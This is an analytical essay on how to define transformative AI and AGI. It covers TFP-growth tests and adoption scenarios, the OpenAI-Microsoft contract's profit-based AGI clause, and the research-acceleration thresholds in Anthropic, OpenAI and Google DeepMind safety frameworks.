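In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) define transformative AI as AI that enables a sustained rise in total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times historical averages. TFP rises when an economy gets more out of the same workers and machines. The three economists say such growth might come from new goods and production processes, much more abundant cognitive labour, or new kinds of economic organisation (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

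In the United States, TFP has grown by about 1 percent a year since the Second World War, so the threshold is between 3 and 5 percent. "At least three to five times" leaves it unclear whether 4 percent would be enough. Wladawsky-Berger also writes in his summary that growth would increase "by" that multiple, which would literally mean a rise from 1 percent to at least 4 percent. An AI that can't raise TFP growth to 3 percent fails the test on every reading.

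Even 3 percent is a demanding threshold. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, report that US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.8 percent a year during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, about 1.4 times its long-run average of 2 percent. They also estimate that if driverless vehicles cut the number of American drivers from 3.5 million to 1.5 million over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 0.17 percentage points a year. Leaving aside the difference between the two measures, raising growth from 1 to 3 percent would take about twelve changes of that size in the same decade.

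### How the model turns use into productivity

Korinek and colleagues built their 2026 model to compare different expectations about AI. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published it. Three quantities in the model determine how much AI raises TFP:

- m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, with each task weighted by how much people earn from it.
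- d is the share of the instances of those tasks in which people actually use AI. Reviewing contracts is a task, and one contract review is an instance.
- a is the productivity gain each time, in logarithms. A value of 0.30 means a gain of about 35 percent, and 0.80 means that productivity slightly more than doubles.

To a first approximation, the rise in TFP is

0.6 × m × d × a.

The formula multiplies by 0.6, labour's share of national income, because a cost saving affects the whole economy in proportion to how much the economy spends on what got cheaper. If AI can affect 30 percent of tasks, people use it in 40 percent of instances and the gain is 0.45, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The model's exact answer is 0.029.

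The quantities m and d "always enter as a product". Suppose one AI can affect half of all tasks but people use it in only a fifth of instances, while another can affect a fifth of tasks and people use it in half of instances. Both are involved in 10 percent of the work, so they raise TFP equally if the gain per use is the same. Productivity statistics alone wouldn't show which AI is more capable and which is more widely used.

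In the formula, AI's effect on TFP depends only on how far the cost of the work falls, whether AI does the work alone or helps a person do it. An AI could therefore pass the TFP test without being able to replace anyone, whereas Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test requires AI that can work without human help. Elsewhere in the model, whether AI works alone or helps a person matters a great deal for wages and unemployment.

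Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the United States and attach no probabilities to them.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (tasks AI can affect) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| d (instances in which people use it) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| a (log gain per use) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| m × d (share of work involving AI) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
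| TFP growth over the previous year | – | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario passes the TFP test. In that scenario GDP grows 15.4 percent, which would still fail Cotra's 20 percent test even if the whole world grew at that rate. The same AI in the same economy can therefore count as transformative under one definition but not the other.

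None of the scenarios includes rapid progress in robotics. AI affects only cognitive occupations, so m cannot exceed their share of US workers, 0.624. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because robots might make it unrealistic after that to assume that AI affects only these occupations.

### Where the starting values come from

The value of 0.14 for m comes from research by Massenkoff and McCrory on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They scored each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks with significant work-related Claude use, counting a task at half weight if Claude only assisted. The average score is 0.22 in cognitive occupations and 0.01 in the rest.

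This is an odd measure of what AI can affect, because it depends on what people already use AI for. A task that Claude could do well but that few people ask it to do counts as zero. The 2030 values instead span researchers' ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly help with. Part of the rise from 0.14 to 0.5 in the extreme scenario could therefore come from people trying AI on more kinds of work, without any improvement in AI itself. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 0.14 is conservative.

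The value for d is based on US Census Bureau surveys. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI. The figure rises to 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms were more likely to use it. Workers used generative AI in their own tasks at 23 percent of firms. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower value, 0.10, because firms that use AI typically use it for only a few tasks, and not every time. This adjustment is a judgement, but it makes little difference to the test. If the true starting value were 0.20, average TFP growth up to 2030 would be only about 0.1 percentage points lower for any given level of use in 2030.

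### The same AI at four levels of use

Suppose that by the start of 2030 AI has the abilities of the extreme scenario, with m at 0.5 and a at 0.8, and only d is uncertain. The formula puts AI's contribution to TFP at about 0.004 in mid-2026, three and a half years earlier. If TFP would have grown by 1 percent a year anyway, its average growth over the period is

1% + (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × d − 0.004) / 3.5.

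| Share of instances in which people use AI in 2030 | Average TFP growth | At least 3%? | At least 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6% a year | No | No |
| 0.2 | 2.3% a year | No | No |
| 0.4 | 3.6% a year | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 5.0% a year | Yes | Just |

These are first-order calculations from the formula, not results that Korinek and colleagues report. Growth reaches 3 percent when d is about 0.31. An AI that could more than double productivity on half of all tasks would fail the test if people used it in a quarter of the possible instances and pass if they used it in a third.

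Weaker AI would need much wider use. With the abilities of the substantial scenario, people would have to use AI in about 90 percent of instances to reach 3 percent growth. With those of the modest scenario, growth would be only about 2 percent even if people used AI every time they could. Even if AI could affect all cognitive work and doubled productivity on it, people would have to use it in about a quarter of instances to reach 3 percent growth.

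The formula somewhat overstates large gains because it leaves out the bottleneck created by work that AI doesn't affect. The exact version of the model includes it. In the extreme scenario, that version puts TFP 13.4 percent above its level without AI, which implies average growth of about 4.5 percent a year since mid-2026. This average is below 5 percent, but growth in the final year is 7.3 percent because m and d both follow S-shaped curves, so most of the gain comes late in the period.

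### How long growth has to last

The meaning of "sustained" determines whether to judge the extreme scenario by its final year or its average. A single year of 7.3 percent growth is not sustained, but the economists' definition, unlike a typical definition of a recession, doesn't specify a minimum duration.

The requirement is hard to meet through adoption alone, because a given AI can spread through the economy only once. With m fixed at 0.5 and a at 0.8, going from today's use to use in every possible instance would add about 0.24 to the logarithm of TFP. Faster adoption makes the threshold easier to reach but uses up this gain sooner. The gain is enough for about twelve years of 3 percent TFP growth, or about six years of 5 percent. If adoption took thirty years, TFP would grow by only about 1.8 percent a year and the AI would never meet the requirement.

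After that, growth would stay high only if AI kept improving. In the extreme scenario, a rises by 0.10 a year. If that continued after people had adopted AI for all cognitive work, the formula would give TFP growth of about 4.7 percent a year. Bottlenecks in other work would make actual growth lower, and increasingly so as the gap widened.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) write that some innovations raise productivity growth while they spread, but the effect fades once the market is saturated. They contrast these with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which lead to many further inventions, and with inventions that improve the process of inventing, such as the microscope. If AI is either of these, its effects could continue long after it has spread.

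Korinek and colleagues include some of this, because a richer economy spends more on research. But by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in the extreme scenario than it would be without AI, because research in their model still depends on physical work and extra research takes decades to have its full effect. They call this a lower bound, since they leave out the possibility that faster research leads to better AI, which then speeds up research again. If that loop is strong, AI could pass the test for longer than calculated here.

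### What factories had to rebuild

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the slow productivity gains from computers with those from electrifying factories. In a typical steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that drove the machines through belts, so managers had to arrange the machines around the shafts instead of around the work.

Electric motors could remove that constraint, but factories first adopted them mainly because they were a cheaper source of power. The biggest gains came later, when managers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in whatever order suited the work, which made effective assembly lines possible. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, this layout took as long as thirty years to become widespread. At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to alternating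 current suited to factories.

The history suggests that a, the gain from each use, also depends on the organisation. The same motor saved much more money in a factory rebuilt around it than in one that kept its old layout. Similarly, an AI that drafts a report in a minute will save little time if five managers then take two weeks to approve it. Fixing a at 0.8 in the calculation above therefore assumes that firms have already made many of the changes they need.

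If AI spread about as fast as electricity did, taking thirty years to reach half of all possible instances, it would add only about 0.4 percentage points to annual TFP growth, even with the abilities of the extreme scenario. Growth of 1.4 percent is far from transformative under this definition, though most office jobs might change completely over those thirty years.

The productivity gains from electricity weren't steady either. In the era of electric motors and the internal combustion engine, US labour productivity grew slowly for about 25 years, sped up between 1915 and 1924, then slowed until 1932. It grew 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. In the late 1920s, someone testing for a sustained rise might have concluded that the boom was over.

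Computers were also slow to spread, taking more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit to reach their long-run share of firms' stock of equipment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research finding that the benefits of a firm's spending on information technology peaked after about seven years. In 1999, investors already expected online shopping to transform retail, but it accounted for 0.2 percent of US retail sales. About two decades later, its share was only approaching 10 percent. Retailers had to build warehouses and delivery networks, and customers had to change their habits.

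One reason for these delays is that successful firms are good at the old way of working, which makes the new one harder to see and less attractive to try. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms more than five years old contribute little to overall productivity growth, because gains at some offset losses at others. If that holds for AI, adoption may depend more on how quickly new firms can take customers from existing ones than on persuading existing firms to adopt it.

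### Investment that the statistics miss

Brynjolfsson and colleagues were trying to explain why US productivity growth had slowed while AI systems were improving quickly. The systems' error rate on a well-known image-recognition test fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2016. Yet US labour productivity growth averaged only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half its rate in the previous decade. The economist Robert Solow had noticed a similar mismatch with computers in 1987.

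They considered whether the hopes for AI were wrong, whether the statistics missed its benefits, and whether a few firms were capturing the gains while others wasted money competing for them. The explanation they found most convincing was that AI was useful but firms had not yet built what they needed to benefit from it. On this view, slow growth today is poor evidence against fast growth later. In US data since 1948, labour productivity growth in one decade explains less than 1 percent of the variation in the next.

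Building those things can also make measured productivity look worse than it is. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. In the first year of an AI project, ten of them stop their usual work to prepare data, redesign procedures and train colleagues. In the second year they return to their usual work, and the reorganised firm produces 115 units.

Statisticians count the ten workers' wages as a cost but typically don't count the new procedures as a product, so they record output falling from 100 units to 90 and then rising by 28 percent. If they valued the reorganisation at what it cost, they would record no change in the first year and a 15 percent rise in the second. Economists call the recorded dip and recovery a J-curve. Across the economy, measured TFP growth is too low when this uncounted investment grows faster than output, and too high when it grows more slowly.

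Hidden investment could change the result of the TFP test, but only if it were very large. To hide one percentage point of growth a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, it would have to rise by about 3.5 percent of national output. That is possible, since firms that install large planning software almost always spend several times more on redesigning their procedures and training staff than on the computers and software. An economy with true TFP growth of 3.5 percent might then have measured TFP growth of 2.5 percent for several years and fail the test, and later have measured growth above 3.5 percent as the investment raised output.

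The TFP test depends on accounting conventions as well as on how many people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI is itself a kind of capital. If statisticians could measure it perfectly and include it among the economy's inputs, they would credit its contribution to capital and record no change in TFP. AI could then greatly increase output and still fail the test. This is unlikely to happen in full, because much of AI's value is in data, skills and procedures that nobody records as assets.

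### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

The historical pattern may not hold for AI, since most office workers already have the equipment they need to use it. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes the speed of diffusion as a big difference between generative AI and earlier general-purpose technologies. According to an IMF article (2025), the productivity gains from computers and communications technology disappointed many people, but they were larger than the early gains from steam and came much faster. If societies have become better at using new technology, thirty years is probably too long an estimate for AI.

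AI might also do some of the reorganising. Motors couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent could write software to connect a firm's old databases, or draft new procedures and train staff to follow them. A sufficiently capable agent might need little reorganisation, because it could use the same programs and answer the same emails as the person it replaced. In that case d would depend partly on capability, and extreme capabilities with very low use would be less likely than the table of four adoption levels makes them look.

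But wide access to AI does not guarantee heavy use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reports that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The starting values in Korinek and colleagues' model imply that AI is involved in 1.4 percent of work, which falls within that range. Narayanan's figures predate the wide use of AI agents, so the share of hours is probably higher now. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, which also suggests rapid growth in use, although agents need far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

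Narayanan adds that slow adoption can hold back the technology itself. AI developers have already trained their systems on much of the internet, and he thinks future systems will have to learn more from doing real work. Driverless cars took decades partly because they had to learn this way. If he is right, low use now also means lower m and a later. The argument seems weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and AI can practise without customers.

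The way managers organise work can also slow adoption. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise a model in which AI makes genius abundant. Firms make little use of it at first because they have designed their work to rarely require solving unusual problems. A company that processes insurance claims by following a checklist, for example, has little use for a genius. The extra intelligence becomes valuable only after managers redesign the work.

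Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from arguments like these that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will unfold over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that its benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They expect this to hold even if AI begins to improve itself, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI resembles earlier inventions. This is a fair objection, because an S-shaped curve looks almost flat near the beginning whether it later takes five years to climb or thirty.

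US productivity growth has risen from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI. In EIG's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the economist Chad Syverson notes that the rise began while investment in AI was still small, and at about the same time as a post-pandemic burst of new businesses and job changes, so AI was probably not the only initial cause. He thinks AI may be contributing now, and that this will become more plausible the longer the faster growth continues. With the mid-2026 values, the formula gives a total increase in TFP from AI of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far.

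Expectations about future use vary widely too. According to Forbes (2026), Korinek, Agrawal and Brynjolfsson helped to organise a 2026 statement warning that AI could bring a larger transformation than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. The American public seems to expect something less dramatic. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, and the median respondent thought that in 2030 people would use AI at work for 40 percent of the tasks it can do. Combined with the median answers about what AI will be able to do and how much time it will save, that implies TFP growth of about 2.2 percent a year. Raising use to 61 percent, the 75th percentile of responses, would raise growth to just over 2.9 percent, still slightly too low to pass the productivity test.

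With the abilities of the extreme scenario, growth would reach 3 percent only if use tripled from its assumed level of 0.10 in three and a half years. That would be extraordinarily fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but it seems possible for software that many workers have already tried. Reaching 0.60 and 5 percent growth in the same time would be far more surprising, because most firms would have to reorganise much of their office work before 2030. Almost all of the difference between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appears after 2027, so earlier productivity figures are little help in telling which one the economy is following.

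## Profit as the milestone: the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal wrote their productivity test for research, so no money depends on when an economy passes it. But OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest investor, signed a contract under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed to use profit to determine when that had happened.

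### How the contract defined AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's public definition as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. A model that could do every remote job but had no robots might meet Fortune's version but would probably fail the original, since remote jobs account for only 46 percent of US wages.

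Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion, in 2019. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it is 36 pages long and defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The technology news site GeekWire reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models if OpenAI's board had declared AGI.

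The 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold for AGI. In December 2024 The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That maximum existed because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019. Microsoft's finance chief remarked at the time that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies.

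The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same report as requiring systems both to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and to generate the $100 billion. The phrase "only when" fits this reading because it makes profit necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit makes a figure of this size plausible. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire and Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Neither outlet connects the memo to the definition of AGI.

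By 2025 the two companies were in conflict over the clause. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* reports that Microsoft was fighting hard to stop OpenAI from limiting its access. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) published the same summary of a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Several other things still depended on the milestone:

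- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its cloud platform, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, would end at AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself, limits on computing power would apply to those models until OpenAI declared AGI.

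The summary does not define AGI. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the contractual definition had not changed, but again did not publish it, so it is unclear whether the panel would have applied the charter's wording, the reported profit test or both. No published term gave the panel power to act before OpenAI declared AGI.

The companies revised the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone, and GeekWire reports that the companies removed it.

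| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What Microsoft stood to lose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Charter definition, almost word for word | OpenAI | Access to future models | Contract shown in court, and press reports |
| 2023 | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, perhaps along with the charter definition | OpenAI | Access to future models | Press reports |
| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, shared revenue and research methods | Official summary |
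| April 2026 | Apparently none | Nobody | Nothing | Official summary, and press reports that the clause is gone |

The companies may have dropped the AGI clause as part of a wider bargain. The Information reported that the immediate cause of the change was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. The companies may also have given up on defining AGI, since OpenAI presented the change as a way to make the partnership more predictable.

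### What a profit test measures

Suppose an AI company has n subscribers and makes a profit of g dollars a month from each. The time it takes to make $100 billion is

years = $100 billion / (12 × n × g).

With 500 million subscribers and a monthly margin of $12 per subscriber, the company makes $72 billion a year and reaches the milestone in about 1.4 years. With the same model and number of subscribers but a margin of $2, it makes $12 billion a year and takes more than eight years.

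The margin can fall this far in many ways. The starting price in the table, $20 a month, is what OpenAI charged when it launched its first ChatGPT subscription in 2023. The other numbers are invented.

| What happens | Monthly price | Monthly cost per subscriber | Margin | Time to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 | $8 | $12 | 1.4 years |
| A rival forces the company to halve its price | $10 | $8 | $2 | 8.3 years |
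| A shortage of power and chips makes the model dearer to run | $20 | $18 | $2 | 8.3 years |
| The company spends another $60 billion a year on research | $20 | $18 | $2 | 8.3 years |

In the last case, the company chooses to delay the milestone, possibly to build a much better model. Profit can also lag far behind the growth of a business. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, but around the end of 2024 it did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If that forecast was right, a tenfold rise in revenue brought OpenAI no closer to $100 billion in total profit.

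The threshold might also have risen. According to the testimony about Microsoft's memo, a footnote showed the projected return rising by 20 percent a year from 2025. If the profit test had followed a cap that grew this way, the company with the $12 margin would have needed two years instead of 1.4, because by then both the cap and its total profit would be $144 billion. The company with the $2 margin would never have reached the milestone, because its profit of $12 billion a year would be less than the $20 billion the cap gained in the first year, and the gap would keep widening.

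A profit test can also be wrong about AI in both directions. A company could make $100 billion from a chatbot that half a billion people like but that replaces almost nobody at work. The requirement in The Decoder's account that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work would prevent this mistake, but not the opposite one, in which AI might change the world enormously while every developer fails the test. If several companies had AI that could do most human work, competition could push the price down to the cost of running it. Customers would then receive nearly all the benefit, and none of the companies would make much profit.

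The profit test makes more sense as a commercial term. Microsoft risked losing its whole investment, and it presumably wanted to keep its access until OpenAI could pay the full return. Rivals and power shortages would reduce OpenAI's ability to pay, so a test of whether Microsoft could safely lose its access should depend on them. But it would be a mistake to treat the result as a measure of how capable the AI is.

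### Whether "ability to generate" solves the problem

The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have met the test before earning the money, perhaps by showing a convincing forecast. It would not have had to wait for customers who were slow to adopt its systems, and spending its income on research might not have counted against it.

Unlike most abilities, the ability to make money depends on other people. A runner who can finish a mile in four minutes can still do so after a faster runner joins the race, but may no longer be able to win. Similarly, a model that could earn $72 billion a year might be able to earn only $12 billion a year as soon as a rival releases an equally good model at half the price.

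The time allowed also matters, and the published quotation from the agreement gives no time limit. Over five years, the company with the $12 margin could make $360 billion and the one with the $2 margin $60 billion, so only the first has the ability to make $100 billion. Over ten years, the second could make $120 billion and would also reach the threshold. With no time limit, almost any profitable company has the ability to make $100 billion eventually.

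The word "ability" means the profit need not have arrived yet, but the milestone still depends on most of the same outside conditions. Cotra's condition that people use AI wherever it is profitable has a similar effect on the growth test. Someone still has to decide which prices, competitors and laws to assume. An expert panel could have made that decision more fairly than OpenAI alone, but its members would have needed expertise in markets as well as AI.

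### Whether anyone can recognise AGI before it has spread

Kapoor and Narayanan's objection in AI Snake Oil applies to the charter definition even without the profit test. The definition describes the state of the world, so they call it a "category error" to judge whether a system outperforms people at their jobs by testing it alone in a laboratory. The answer depends on what firms build around the system and what society permits, as in their example of the medical researcher. They also doubt that a simulation could settle the matter, and conclude that people can judge whether a system was AGI only after AI has spread.

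They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its effects were immediate. But when OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

They also point out that the mix of economically valuable work changes as AI makes some tasks cheap, because those tasks lose value and people move to others. Suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 60 percent of the value of all work, and competition then cuts the price of those tasks by 90 percent. Their value falls from 60 to 6, while the other tasks are still worth 40. The AI now does only 6/46, or about 13 percent, of economically valuable work, although it can still do everything it could before. Karnofsky's definition avoids this problem by using the jobs and wages of 2016, but the charter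 gives no date.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't think other kinds of definition work better. Researchers can't easily observe whether a system reasons or understands as people do. Tests of behaviour are easier to run, but they encourage developers to build systems that score well without being useful. A panel that judged OpenAI's models on a fixed set of tasks would have created the same incentive, especially with billions of dollars at stake.

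They go too far in claiming that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When they wrote the essay, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's future models if OpenAI had declared AGI. That loss would have come from a contract rather than from the technology, so their main argument still holds. But the contract shows that people sometimes need to decide whether a milestone has been reached, even if the date has no deeper significance.

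Their argument also doesn't rule out every use of an impact-based definition. They object that such definitions give no way to anticipate the result of slow diffusion. That matters for someone who has to act in advance, but many agreements can be settled in retrospect. When one company buys another, it sometimes agrees to pay more later if the business reaches a certain profit. That profit depends on competitors, interest rates and luck, but accountants can still determine whether the business reached it. Microsoft and OpenAI could have used $100 billion in audited profit in the same way.

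A retrospective test is much worse when the purpose is to prevent something. In its charter, for example, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, because a race could leave too little time for safety. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If "success" means that AI has actually overtaken people across most of the economy, OpenAI would have to forecast robots, laws and adoption as well as the other project's research. It might correctly expect adoption to take ten years and keep racing against a project whose AI was almost finished. The commitment makes more sense if "AGI" refers to what the system could do.

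### Estimating an effect under stated conditions

Someone who needs to act in advance can still estimate an effect if they write down the conditions they are assuming. In stress tests, for example, bank regulators specify a recession, with a certain rise in unemployment and fall in house prices, and estimate how much each bank would lose. The estimate can be useful even if the recession never happens.

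For the profit milestone, the estimate could be that a system would make $100 billion within three years if it had 500 million subscribers and a margin of at least $5.56 per subscriber per month. If the margin turned out to be $2, the company would miss the milestone even though it hadn't overestimated the model. Someone who knew only that the company had missed it couldn't tell whether the model was weak or a price war had cut the margin. In the notation I(s, w), the estimate holds w fixed, which lets us compare two systems in the same world, or one system in several worlds.

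Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that conditional estimates don't remove the difficulty, because nobody knows how a new system will perform in real jobs, whatever prices and laws they assume. This problem is less serious where people have already used the system on a smaller scale, as with Waymo's cars. A company that has sold an AI product to a million people has learned something about selling it to ten million. The problem is serious for forecasts about the whole economy, and conditional estimates are likely to be worst for the largest effects, since no pilot project resembles an economy in which AI does most of the work.

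They would also make poor contract terms, because whoever chose the conditions would largely choose the result. OpenAI would have argued for assuming high prices and few rivals, and Microsoft for assuming thin margins. Fixed dates and a limit on total payments leave much less to argue about and suit companies that mainly want to know what they will pay and receive. A date would be much less useful to someone who wants to take precautions before AI becomes dangerous, because the danger may arrive before the date does.

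## Research speed as the milestone: AI companies' safety thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for dangerous AI and lists the precautions the company intends to take at each one. All three frameworks include a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The companies worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), new capabilities and risks could then emerge too fast for the company's current oversight to catch.

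A company can watch for this by testing whether its models can do a researcher's job or by checking whether progress has sped up. The frameworks use both approaches.

### The thresholds in late 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two alternative conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

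OpenAI has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that the model causes "a generational model improvement", such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a new generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

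This wording dates from April 2025 and may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach in May, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the document by August. The self-improvement category was still in use in November, when OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document with a section on evaluations for the High level. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the two Critical indicators.

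Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in April 2026, has separate levels for accelerating AI development and for automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, for about the same total cost.

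| Threshold | Capability terms | Impact terms | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Can replace all its researchers and research engineers | Progress at double the usual rate | Close monitoring of AI development, and outside review of risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | – | As useful as an assistant for every researcher | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent | A model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until safeguards exist |
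| Google DeepMind, acceleration | – | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can replace any AI research team at Google | – | The strongest security of the three levels it recommends |

OpenAI's High level is the hardest to classify because it refers to impact but describes that impact by comparison with a person of a certain skill.

Two of the capability conditions include a cost limit, so whether a model meets them depends partly on prices, as with Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test. A model that could do all of Anthropic's research for twice what its researchers earn would qualify, but would stop qualifying if a chip shortage tripled the price of running it.

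### The same model in two companies

The impact conditions depend on much more than price. Let p be the share of research time that AI can shorten, and s the factor by which it shortens it. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose two companies use the same model, with s = 9, and a typical research project used to take each of them 100 days. At the first company, researchers spent 90 of those days writing code, fixing faults and analysing results, and 10 waiting for experiments to run. The model cuts the 90 days to 10, so the project now takes 20 days. Research is five times as fast, which meets a fivefold test like OpenAI's lagging indicator.

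The second company has fewer chips for each researcher, so experiments wait in a queue and take up 50 of the 100 days. The model cuts the other 50 days to about 5.6, and the project takes 55.6 days. Research is only 1.8 times as fast, so the same model fails the fivefold test and would also fail a twofold one. Even a model that did its share of the work instantly would leave those 50 days unchanged, so it could at most double this company's research speed.

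The speedup depends on staff numbers as well as chips. If the second company hired more researchers without buying more chips, the queue would get longer and p would fall. If it bought enough chips to cut the waiting from 50 days to 10, a project would take about 15.6 days with the model and 60 days without it. The same model would then speed up the company's research by a factor of 3.9 instead of 1.8.

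The purchase also makes it hard to tell how much of the speedup is due to the model and how much to the chips. Compared with the original 100 days, research is now 6.4 times as fast. The chips alone would have made it 1.7 times as fast and the model alone 1.8 times. Those multiply to only about 3, and the rest of the speedup comes from having both. This is probably why Anthropic asks only whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

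Part of p depends on the model. A better model might choose experiments more carefully and so need fewer, which would shorten the queue. It might also take over work that people now keep for themselves. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to reporting the results, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings for each new generation of models would show whether p is rising, though a company would also need to know how much time each task takes.

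### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research

Anthropic's impact condition is about progress in AI capabilities, which is harder to speed up than research. In its policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

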